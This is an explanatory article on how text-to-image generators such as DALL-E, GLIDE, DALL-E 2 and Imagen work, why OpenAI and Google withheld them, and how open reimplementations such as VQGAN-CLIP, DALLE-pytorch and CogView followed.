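# Open reimplementations of text-to-image generators after DALL-E and Imagen

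## How text-to-image generators work, and how to date an open copy

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The best known early ones, announced in 2021 and 2022, were OpenAI's DALL-E and DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen. Both companies published papers describing their models but withheld the models themselves, citing misuse among their reasons. Volunteers, academics and a start-up then released open generators, including DALL-E mini (later Craiyon), community versions of Imagen, and Stable Diffusion.

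A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work once it is trained. A system is open if it has open weights, meaning that anyone may download them, modify them and run the model without its maker. With hosted access, people instead use the model on its maker's servers, and the maker can filter, log and refuse requests. A reimplementation is new code, sometimes with newly trained weights, that outsiders build from the published description of an unreleased model. How quickly they can build one depends on how the models work and on what counts as a copy.

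### Captions, tokens and transformers

All these generators learn from pictures paired with captions, mostly from the web. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI collected 250 million pairs for DALL-E. Each training step feeds pairs to a network, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Google trained Imagen's main network for 2.5 million steps of 2,048 pairs each on 256 of its own AI chips, so copying the procedure from the paper is far easier than matching the hardware.

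A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, since networks compute with numbers. Developers can train this encoder with the rest of the system or use one that is already trained. For Google's Imagen, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) used T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, and left its weights unchanged. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, they report that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the image network did.

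The image side often needs compression too. An autoencoder combines an encoder network, which compresses a picture, with a decoder network, which rebuilds it. DALL-E's autoencoder is also a tokeniser, because its compressed form is a grid of discrete codes. It turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into 32 by 32 tokens, each one of 8,192 possible values, which shortens the sequence by a factor of 192.

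A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, then treats caption and picture as a single sequence of up to 256 text tokens and exactly 1,024 image tokens. It learns the probability of each token given all those before it:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

To make a picture, the program gives the model the text tokens, samples the first image token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the grid is full. The decoder then converts the grid to pixels. OpenAI's researchers usually generated 512 candidate images for a caption and kept the ones that a separate model ranked as the best matches.

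DALL-E's transformer has 12 billion weights and takes up about 24 gigabytes, more than any one of the graphics cards OpenAI trained it on could hold. Compression also loses fine detail such as fur or the writing on a shopfront, and doubling the width and height of the grid quadruples the number of tokens. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives the example of one picture taking thirty seconds to generate on a graphics processor.

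### Removing noise

DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion use a different method. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. The version that most later work builds on comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. In training, the program takes a real picture $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

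$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The fixed number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so that $x_1$ is almost the clean picture and $x_{1000}$ almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy picture and the step number and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

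$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a more complicated bound on likelihood, dropping the weighting terms because the simpler loss gave better pictures. It is also short enough for a competent outsider to program from the paper.

Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts with a canvas of noise, and at each step it subtracts part of the network's noise estimate and adds back a little fresh noise. In a text-to-image generator, the network also receives the encoded caption $c$, and its estimate becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$.

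Running a large network hundreds of times on a large picture takes a lot of computation, so Imagen first makes a picture of only 64 by 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models then enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side. Stable Diffusion instead removes noise from an autoencoder's compressed version of the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes this method.

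### Guidance

A diffusion model with a caption as input tends to follow it only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. An earlier technique steered the picture with a separate classifier, which developers had to train on noisy images. Ho and Salimans got rid of the classifier by discarding the label or caption at random for some training examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without it. At each step of generation the program asks for both estimates and exaggerates the difference. The clearest way of writing this is in the paper on GLIDE, an OpenAI diffusion model that preceded DALL-E 2, by Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021):

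$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\bigr)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is an empty caption and $s$ is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one pixel the network estimates 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it. At $s=1$ the program uses 0.3, the ordinary estimate. At $s=3$ it uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, well above both of the network's estimates. Notation differs between papers, which can cause mistakes when rebuilding a model. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the captioned estimate minus $w$ times the uncaptioned one, so their $w$ equals $s-1$, while the $w$ in the Imagen paper equals $s$.

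Stronger guidance makes the pictures match the prompt better but reduces their variety, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). Too much guidance also spoils them. Saharia and colleagues traced the garish colours of strongly guided pictures to pixel values outside the range of the training data, and they rescaled the values at every step to keep them within that range.

### CLIP

OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how it works. One encoder $f$ turns a picture $x$ into a vector and another, $g$, does the same for a caption $c$. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

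$$\mathrm{sim}(x,c)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(c)\rVert}$$

At each training step, the researchers took a batch of $N$ pictures with their $N$ captions and adjusted both encoders to raise the scores of the $N$ true pairs and lower those of the $N^2-N$ false ones. Each batch had 32,768 true pairs, and so over a billion possible pairings. The training set held 400 million pairs.

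DALL-E used a CLIP-type model to rank its candidate pictures. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes DALL-E 2, which relies on CLIP more heavily. A network called the prior takes the caption and produces the CLIP vector that a fitting picture would have. A diffusion model, the decoder, turns that vector into a small picture, and two more diffusion models enlarge it. Anyone copying DALL-E 2 therefore has to train four networks besides CLIP. When asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, DALL-E 2 often mixes up the colours, probably because a CLIP vector does not record which colour belongs to which object.

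### Measuring quality

Whether an open model is as good as a closed one is partly a matter of measurement, and the standard measure is a poor one. Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID) in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). An existing image classifier, Inception, converts each picture into 2,048 numbers. One then takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those numbers for a set of real pictures ($r$) and a set of generated ones ($g$), and computes

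$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\bigl(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better. The real pictures usually come from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

The FID formula assumes that the features of both image sets follow a bell-shaped distribution, which real image features often don't. *FLD+* (2024) gives an example of two plainly different distributions that have the same mean and covariance, and so get a distance of zero. The estimate also changes with the number of images, a bias that *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) calls substantial. When Nichol and colleagues removed the 21% of COCO images that resembled their training data, GLIDE's FID rose from 12.24 to 12.89, and they attributed most of the rise to the smaller set. Blurring can also change the ranking.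 In the DALL-E paper, Ramesh and colleagues' model scored slightly worse on FID than the best earlier one, but about 6 points better than its rivals after they slightly blurred all the images.

More seriously, FID can move the wrong way. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) showed that stronger guidance or more noise-removal steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised individual pictures' scores on an automatic quality measure but made FID worse. For the added steps, they traced two thirds of the increase in FID to one direction in the classifier's features, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object. COCO contains many cluttered scenes, so simpler pictures count as further from it. *M3-Score* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that FID can conflict with human ratings and even improve when images are distorted.

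Published figures also differ sometimes. The GLIDE and DALL-E 2 papers report an FID of about 28 for DALL-E, while the Imagen paper reports 17.89, a gap larger than Imagen's own score of 7.27. An open model that "matches DALL-E on FID" could therefore be matching either figure.

Human preference tests are better evidence. In the GLIDE tests, raters saw two pictures side by side and chose the more realistic one, or the one that better fitted the caption, with a tie counting as half a win for each. They preferred GLIDE to DALL-E 87% of the time for realism and 69% for fit, even though CLIP had been used to select DALL-E's best candidates. The same paper shows how an automatic score can mislead. Steering a diffusion model directly towards a high CLIP score raised that score more than classifier-free guidance did, yet raters preferred classifier-free guidance. The paper's ratings imply that it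 would win about 71% of comparisons for realism and 62% for fit. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the CLIP steering had exploited errors in CLIP.

FID and human ratings also gave different results for DALL-E 2. Its FID was better than GLIDE's (10.39 against 12.24), but raters preferred it for realism in only 48.9% of comparisons, which is a tie given the 3.1-point margin of error. Raters preferred GLIDE for fit to the caption, and chose DALL-E 2 for variety in 70.5% of comparisons.

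Google added a harder set of prompts called DrawBench, which has 200 prompts in 11 categories, such as counting, spatial relations and misspelled words. Raters compare eight pictures from each model, and they preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2. These tests still depend on who picks the prompts and settings. A more basic problem with a withheld model is that outsiders cannot run their own prompts through it and have to rely on the pictures and scores its maker chose to publish.

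### Four dates for one copy

A laboratory can publish a model's paper, code, weights and training data separately, and OpenAI withheld different parts for different models. For DALL-E, it published a paper and the tokeniser's code but not the transformer's weights, so *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a benchmark of food pictures, tested two public reimplementations instead. For CLIP, it released the code and weights but not the 400 million image-text pairs used for training. Others built similar datasets, including the open LAION dataset, which *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes was filtered with CLIP itself. For GLIDE, OpenAI released only a small version trained on filtered images.

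It follows that no single date marks the moment when a withheld model "became open". Four are worth keeping apart:

- The announcement is the day the maker first presents the closed model to the public.
- First open code is the day an outsider publishes a program that implements the design, whether or not anyone has trained it.
- First open weights that work at all is the day anyone can download a trained model that draws recognisable pictures for ordinary prompts.
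- First open weights of comparable quality is the day such a model does about as well as the closed one, preferably in a human preference test and otherwise on FID under matching conditions.

The lag is the time from the announcement of a generator to the release of an open model of a stated quality. It depends heavily on the quality chosen. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory announces a generator called Easel but does not release it.

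| Event | Invented date | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory announces Easel | 1 March | none |
| A volunteer publishes code for the design | 15 March | 2 weeks |
| Students release weights that draw recognisable but smeared pictures | 1 September | 6 months |
| A start-up releases weights that raters like as much as Easel | 1 June, next year | 15 months |

Easel took two weeks, six months or fifteen months to become open, depending on what counts as open. Other programmers had the design after two weeks, but someone who wanted to forge a convincing photograph had to wait fifteen months. That last figure also depends on how quality is measured. If another group had released a model on 1 January that matched Easel's FID, but raters still preferred Easel three times out of four, measuring by FID would give ten months instead of fifteen.

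A lag doesn't always measure how long copying took. The start-up may have been working on its own design before 1 March, in which case the fifteen months are a poor measure of how long it takes to rebuild Easel from a paper. Stable Diffusion is a real example, since the research behind it was public before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

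## What OpenAI and Google withheld, and the reasons they gave

OpenAI announced the text-to-image generators DALL-E, GLIDE and DALL-E 2 between January 2021 and April 2022, and Google announced Imagen in May 2022. Both companies withheld one or more of the weights, code and public access for each model, but they kept back different things.

| Model | Announced | What outsiders got | What the company kept |
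|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | January 2021 | Paper, image tokeniser, and CLIP as a separate model | Transformer weights, training data, any means of entering a prompt |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | Paper, a small generator and a CLIP model, both trained on filtered images | The full-size model and its training data |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Paper, and hosted access for a growing number of people | Weights, code, training data |
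| Imagen | May 2022 | Paper | Weights, code, any public demo |

### DALL-E

OpenAI announced the first model, DALL·E, on 5 January 2021. Readers could browse pictures for captions that OpenAI had prepared, but they could not enter their own. They saw only the 32 pictures that CLIP ranked highest for each caption, so they saw DALL·E at its best.

OpenAI (2022) dates the open release of CLIP to the same month. The company also released DALL-E's image tokeniser. Neither can produce a picture from a caption without DALL-E's transformer, which OpenAI did not release.

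The announcement gives no reason for withholding DALL-E. In its only passage on possible harm, which is two sentences long, OpenAI said it expected generative models to have broad effects on society and planned to study three of them later: the effect on jobs, bias in the pictures, and longer-term ethical challenges. The announcement does not mention misuse by name, although in one demonstration DALL-E drew the head of a well-known figure from a series of angles, consistently enough to make a smooth animation. The announcement is therefore not evidence that OpenAI withheld DALL-E to prevent misuse. OpenAI made that argument in detail eleven months later, about GLIDE.

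### GLIDE

The full GLIDE used one network of 3.5 billion weights to make small pictures and another of 1.5 billion to enlarge them. It could also edit photographs through inpainting, in which a user erased part of a picture and described what should fill the gap. Nichol and colleagues concluded that an unrestricted release would greatly reduce the skill needed to make believable deepfakes and disinformation. People could already forge pictures with existing tools, so the concern was marginal risk, the harm that a release would add.

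OpenAI trained a smaller model to release instead. The company gathered several hundred million new images, mostly different from those used to train DALL-E and CLIP. It removed pictures containing people, along with some violent images and hate symbols, and trained a model with 300 million parameters on the rest. When researchers tested the model with adversarial prompts, they found no case in which it produced a recognisable image of a person.

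The filtered model was a much weaker generator, only partly because it was smaller. The researchers also trained a 300-million-weight model on the full dataset. Going by the ratings, people would prefer the 3.5-billion-weight model to this one in about 65% of comparisons for realism and 60% for fit to the caption. But both models trained on the full dataset were much better than the filtered one at harmless but unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator.

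Nichol and colleagues then tested what other people could do with the filtered model by putting it into Katherine Crowson's public program, which uses CLIP to steer a diffusion model. The public version of CLIP had been trained on unfiltered images, and with it the filtered model produced some recognisable facial expressions and some hateful imagery. However, a diffusion model that was already public produced pictures of about the same quality with the same CLIP. The researchers made a similar comparison for the new CLIP model they planned to release, and it did not significantly improve pictures of violence or people on the prompts they tried.

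Of the four cases, this release decision is the most carefully argued, because it compares the new model with what people already had. However, an unfiltered CLIP could partly undo the filtering. The released model could also still do inpainting, and the researchers left it to others to study how inpainting might be misused.

OpenAI also found bias in the filtered model. For the prompt "toys for girls", it produced more pink toys and stuffed animals than for "toys for boys", and its pictures of "a religious place" often followed Western stereotypes. Stronger guidance made these biases worse. OpenAI released the model anyway, so at this stage it did not consider bias a sufficient reason to withhold a model.

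### DALL-E 2's safeguards

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, raters preferred DALL-E 2 to the first DALL-E in 88.8% of comparisons for realism and 71.7% for fit to the caption. Alongside the model, OpenAI published a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and limits. The card's central warning, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's entry on DALL-E 2, is that without enough guardrails people could use such models for "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content". The card also warns that the models could change how much people trust pictures in general.

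OpenAI responded by withholding the weights, running the model on its own servers and adding safeguards at each stage, starting with the training data. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how researchers trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content among hundreds of millions of captioned images. They started each classifier with a few hundred examples of images to remove and images to keep. People then labelled images the classifier had flagged, which reduced false alarms, and images similar to those it had missed, which helped it catch more of the unwanted content.

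The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of what they removed was harmless. OpenAI accepted this because further training can always teach a model something new, but making it forget is much harder. The same reasoning counts against releasing the weights, because anyone who has them can weaken the filters' protection by training the model on the kind of material they removed.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained one GLIDE model on the full data and another on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and graphic material when prompted for it, but was more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered one generated almost only men. Filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often,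 and that the classifiers might be biased.

It corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight. A further classifier looked at each image $x$ and estimated the probability that it came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one. The researchers then multiplied that image's share of the training loss by

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

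If the classifier gave an image a 0.8 probability of being "unfiltered", the image's weight was 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it counted as if it appeared four times. Weighting shrank the changes for "man" and "woman" to about 1% each.

OpenAI also removed near-duplicate images, almost a quarter of the dataset, because earlier models had sometimes reproduced training images, which raised copyright and privacy questions. In a test with 50,000 prompts, the researchers found a few hundred such copies before the change and none after it.

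Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that in February 2022, before the model's launch, OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to red-team it, or attack it to find its faults. One of their main recommendations was to give only trusted users access at first, and OpenAI followed it. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told KQED that the company had consulted universities and civil society groups on disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful imagery involving children.

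DALL-E 2 used classifiers called safety filters to block prompts and uploaded pictures judged to break the rules, which banned violent, adult and political content, among other things. NPR, which had early access, reported in a story carried by Michigan Public (2022) that a forbidden prompt produced no image and instead brought up a warning that repeated attempts could lead to suspension. Automated systems and human reviewers also watched for misuse.

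OpenAI had separate rules for faces, and its reasons for them changed. In May 2022, it asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) presented this as a precaution against bias. By July, the stated aim was to prevent deception. The system now rejected uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and OpenAI had added techniques to stop it from generating photorealistic faces of real people.

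Another change, aimed only at bias, made the system produce a more varied set of people when a prompt mentioned a person, such as a firefighter, without giving race or gender. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI found that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Outside researchers noticed that the system seemed to add words such as "black" and "female" to prompts without telling the user. A company can easily do this on its own servers, but it cannot make people who run a model on their own computers do the same.

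### From 200 users to open sign-up

OpenAI said the preview began in April 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. Vox put the number at about 400, including OpenAI employees and board members. Nobody could use the images commercially. NPR reported that each user could make 50 images a day, a limit OpenAI had set to reduce the load on its servers.

On 18 May OpenAI said it would admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. Early users had made more than 3 million images by then. According to Jang, the company's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 such images, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible.

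The figure is encouraging but weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work for the public. OpenAI had chosen many of these users because it trusted them. The count also includes only violations that someone noticed, in pictures that the filters had let through.

On 20 July OpenAI announced that it would invite one million people from the DALL·E waiting list over the following weeks, and on 28 September it dropped the waiting list. By then, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day. At that rate, users made as many images in a day and a half as the early users had made in about six weeks.

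OpenAI said that the preview had made this possible by helping it improve the filters that reject sexual and violent requests and build new ways of detecting misuse. That is plausible, but the announcements of May, July and September give no error rates for the filters, so outsiders could not tell how much they had improved. OpenAI never released the weights, and its developer page for DALL·E 2 now lists the model as shut down.

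### Imagen

Google published its Imagen paper in May 2022 without code, weights or a demo. Even rival researchers had to ask each other for images. Saharia and colleagues thank three OpenAI researchers for permission to use DALL-E 2 samples and for supplying GLIDE samples. Their paper ends with a long ethics statement that gives several kinds of reasons for withholding Imagen.

The researchers devote the least space in their statement to misuse. They name harassment and the spread of misinformation as malicious uses, and also mention concerns about bias and social exclusion. They say these considerations together informed their decision not to release code or a public demo, but they do not estimate how likely the misuse was or say which safeguards would be enough to prevent it.

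Google trained Imagen on about 460 million image-text pairs from internal collections and about 400 million from LAION-400M, a public list of web image addresses with captions. It filtered part of the data to remove pornography and toxic language. But an audit of LAION-400M had found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and Saharia and colleagues cite that audit as a reason Imagen was unsuitable for public use at the time. They add that Imagen's text encoder was trained on uncurated web text and so inherited the biases of large language models.

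The remaining reasons were biases in the pictures. In a small internal assessment, the researchers found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when it drew people at work. Its pictures of activities, events and objects also showed cultural bias. The researchers gave no figures for these biases and left a thorough study to later work.

Google's researchers do give figures showing that Imagen was worse at drawing people than other things. When raters had to say which looked more real, an Imagen picture or an actual photograph, they chose Imagen's about 39% of the time, and about 44% when prompts that mentioned people were left out. The researchers also warn that a generator can leave out the rarer kinds of image in its training data, which would worsen the effects of a biased dataset.

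The project's web page, Google Research's *Imagen*, has a shorter version of the statement, in which the company rules out public use "without further safeguards in place". In both versions, Google promises future work on a framework for "responsible externalization" that would weigh the value of outside audits against the risks of unrestricted access.

A company can respond to deliberate misuse by controlling who uses the model and for what. Bias needs a different remedy because it affects even people with no bad intentions, such as a teacher who asks for pictures of scientists and gets only men. The bias remains whether the model runs on Google's servers or on the teacher's own computer. This may be why Google refused even hosted access, although it did not give this reason in its statement. OpenAI knew of similar biases in DALL-E 2 but still opened it to users. Miles Brundage, its head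 of policy research, told Vox that nobody had a foolproof answer to bias, and that much of the work for now was "being transparent and upfront with users about the remaining limitations".

The two aims can also conflict. OpenAI found that its filters for sexual and violent images made the bias against women worse. The complaint about LAION-400M is different because that dataset was already public, so withholding Imagen could not keep it from anyone who wanted to train a generator.

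Google offered later versions of Imagen to the public, but only as hosted services. It released Imagen 2 in December 2023, nineteen months after the first paper. People with a Google account could later use Imagen through the Gemini assistant and the ImageFX site, and businesses could use it through Google's cloud service, Vertex AI. Google has since discontinued the series and now generates images with its Gemini models.

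In 2026 both companies still generate pictures on their own servers, with more checks than in 2022. For ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026), OpenAI has a language model review each request before it reaches the image generator. A second model checks the text and any uploaded pictures, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. With one version of the new model, 1.09% of the prompts got a forbidden picture past every check, compared with 1.64% for the previous release, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also attaches a record of origin to its pictures and marks them with SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed. Google also uses SynthID and filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a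 model that also edits video, states that the company is restricting the model's ability to change what people say.

### Commercial motives

Money and rivalry also influenced OpenAI. Brundage told Vox that some of its researchers were keen to release DALL-E 2 "because they were seeing that others were catching up". In July 2022 the company began to charge for images beyond a free monthly allowance. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) set the price at $15 for about 460 images, roughly three cents each, and gave users the right to sell what they made. By September OpenAI was testing a version that other businesses could build into their own products.

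The safety reasons may still have been sincere. For the first three months OpenAI allowed only non-commercial use, a stricter policy than for its text generator GPT-3, which vetted companies could use commercially from the start. But a paid service is easier to sell when nobody can download the model, so caution and commercial interest both favoured keeping the weights private, and it is hard to tell from OpenAI's conduct which mattered more.

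There is less evidence that Google had a commercial motive. Saharia and colleagues describe Imagen as research and say that products for end users were largely outside its scope. They give no commercial reason in that statement for withholding it. Google later sold access to Imagen through its cloud service, which shows that the technology had commercial value, but not that Google withheld it in 2022 for that reason.

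### The harm-prevention case

Neither company set out its reasoning on misuse step by step. That reasoning supports publishing the paper while withholding the weights only if four premises are all true. If they are, a company can share its research and still prevent harm that a full release would have caused.

1. Hosted access prevents misuse. A company that runs the model itself can refuse prompts, inspect pictures and close accounts, and it loses all of these powers once people have the weights. OpenAI's figures from May 2022 show that it caught some violations. They cannot show how many it missed.

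2. Delay gives the company time to build safeguards. OpenAI did add restrictions on faces and revise its filters between April and September 2022, and it credited its early users with helping. Google also wanted further safeguards first, but its statement sets no timetable and does not define what would count as enough.

3. No equivalent model is available in the meantime. Filters on OpenAI's servers do little good if the people they are meant to stop can download a comparable generator from someone else. Nichol and colleagues took this seriously when they compared their small GLIDE model with public software. By the time DALL-E 2 appeared, some of OpenAI's own researchers believed that competitors were close behind.

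4. Publishing the method does not defeat the purpose. This can be true if copying a model from its paper takes data, computing power or skill that most people who would misuse it lack. The Imagen paper makes copying easier than the phrase "no code" suggests: it gives the size of each network and the number of training steps, and its appendix includes reference code for the method of keeping pixel values in range. The mere announcement of a model may also encourage copying. OpenAI acknowledged in DALL-E 2's system card that demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest more in it, even if the preview itself did no direct harm.

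## The first copies of DALL-E and of its training data

Programmers began copying DALL-E on the day OpenAI announced it, 5 January 2021, but no one released a trained copy for months. In the meantime, people made pictures from prompts using CLIP, which OpenAI had released that same month.

### Steering pictures with CLIP

CLIP can score pictures but can't generate them. Katherine Crowson of EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer collective, therefore paired it with VQGAN, an autoencoder that Esser, Rombach and Ommer had published in 2020. Like DALL-E's tokeniser, VQGAN turns pictures into grids of codes and back. It doesn't take text as input, so CLIP has to connect the picture to the prompt.

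Crowson made the method public in April 2021. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe it as a loop:

1. The program starts with random pixels and encodes them as a grid of vectors, $z$.
2. VQGAN's decoder $G$ turns the grid into a picture.
3. The program cuts many random crops from the picture, then flips and distorts them, shifts their colours and adds noise.
4. CLIP converts the crops and the prompt into vectors, and the program measures how far apart they are on average.
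5. Working backwards through CLIP and the decoder, the program calculates how each number in $z$ should change to bring the crops closer to the prompt. It adjusts them all slightly and goes back to step 2.

With $A_k$ for the $k$-th altered crop, and $f$ and $g$ for CLIP's picture and text encoders, the program tries to minimise

$$L(z)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d\bigl(f(A_k(G(z))),\,g(c)\bigr)+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^2$$

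The distance $d$ falls as CLIP's score rises. The correction computed from a single view of the picture is erratic, so the method averages over many crops to steady it. The second term keeps the numbers in $z$ small. The researchers found that without it, the pictures contained patches of unwanted texture.

The loop changes only $z$ and leaves the weights of both networks fixed, so the method needed no further training. The two networks together have 227 million weights, compared with DALL-E's 12 billion. Ryan Murdock, another programmer, developed a very similar technique at about the same time but did not release it.

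Skipping the training made generation slow. Crowson and colleagues ran the loop 400 times for each picture, each time passing forwards and backwards through the decoder and CLIP. On a V100, a graphics processor made for data centres, one picture took 188 seconds. A small trained copy of DALL-E took 16 seconds on the same processor, and OpenAI's filtered GLIDE took 10. On the older K80, available free through Google's Colab service, a picture took almost 16 minutes. The researchers also write that a run in Colab takes under three minutes, but all their timings for the method are longer. Still, training a model is only worthwhile for someone who wants a lot of pictures. They estimated that, with training included, the small DALL-E copy became more efficient overall after roughly 16,000 pictures, and filtered GLIDE after about 384,000.

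The pictures also looked artificial. The loss measures only how well a picture matches the text according to CLIP, not how realistic it looks, and CLIP can give a high score to a picture that people find odd. OpenAI's researchers had suspected the same weakness when they steered GLIDE with CLIP. Crowson and colleagues say that photorealism was not their main goal, and many of their best examples are paintings and sketches.

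The researchers asked people to rate how well pictures fitted twelve prompts, from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, and the best version of filtered GLIDE averaged 3.3. These ratings are good evidence that VQGAN-CLIP followed prompts, at least for the kind of prompts its makers chose. They provide little evidence about realism, because the raters were told to put fit before quality. They also don't show how VQGAN-CLIP compared with the full DALL-E or GLIDE. The researchers had asked to study both models, but the OpenAI teams behind them refused.

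*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes VQGAN-CLIP as needing a lot of technical skill and leaving visible artefacts that marked its pictures as synthetic. The artefacts did make it a poor tool for forging photographs. The early notebooks did require skill, but this soon changed. By spring 2022, more than a dozen commercial apps offered VQGAN-CLIP as a service, and people had used it over 10 million times on sites such as NightCafe and Wombo Art.

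### Code in January, weights months later

Phil Wang, a programmer who publishes as lucidrains, created the repository *DALLE-pytorch* (lucidrains, 2021) on the evening of 5 January 2021, though the first working version of the program may have come later. OpenAI did not publish its paper until February, so Wang had to guess at details missing from the announcement. For example, OpenAI had said that its transformer saved computation by letting image tokens attend to only some of the other tokens. Wang tried to reconstruct the pattern from what the project page calls "the scant details released".

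Users of the program could load OpenAI's released tokeniser or substitute VQGAN, which represented each picture with 256 tokens instead of 1,024. A transformer with full attention compares every token with every other, so a quarter of the tokens means a sixteenth of the comparisons. Volunteers could therefore experiment on modest hardware. Their first models were tiny compared with OpenAI's 64-layer transformer. One person trained a six-layer model on 2,000 landscape pictures, and another spent 24 hours training a two-layer model on 50,000 pictures of clothes. For people who wanted pictures straight away, the project page recommended Deep Daze and Big Sleep, two other programs that used CLIP to steer image generation.

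EleutherAI opened its own repository, *DALL-E in Mesh-Tensorflow* (2021), on 9 January. The code runs on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and its developers expected it to handle models at least as large as DALL-E. They had no suitable training data, so as a stand-in their program downloaded CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures only 32 pixels wide, and attached random captions. The developers wrote that a public dataset was "in the works" and that there were "No pretrained models... Yet". The note about pretrained models was still there after they last changed the repository in February 2022.

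The groups that did release trained copies in 2021 had companies or large institutions behind them.

| Project | Date | Weights in the transformer | Training pairs | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E (OpenAI, United States) | 5 January 2021 | 12 billion | 250 million | Paper and tokeniser |
| DALLE-pytorch (Phil Wang) | 5 January 2021 | Chosen by the user | None supplied | Code |
| DALL-E in Mesh-Tensorflow (EleutherAI) | 9 January 2021 | Meant for 12 billion or more | None supplied | Code |
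| CogView (Tsinghua University and Alibaba, China) | May 2021 | 4 billion | 30 million | Code and weights |
| ruDALL-E Malevich (Sber, Russia) | November 2021 | 1.3 billion | 120 million | Code and weights |
| minDALL-E (Kakao Brain, South Korea) | December 2021 | 1.3 billion | 14 million | Code, and weights for non-commercial use |

CogView is only partly a copy of DALL-E. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) say in *CogView* that they arrived at the idea independently and that OpenAI released its version first. The two designs are very close, down to the size of the token grid and the number of possible values for each token. The researchers trained the model on Chinese captions, using 512 V100 processors. Their paper gives a GitHub address for the code and models but doesn't say when they uploaded the weights, so the first open weights of this kind probably date from May 2021 at the earliest.

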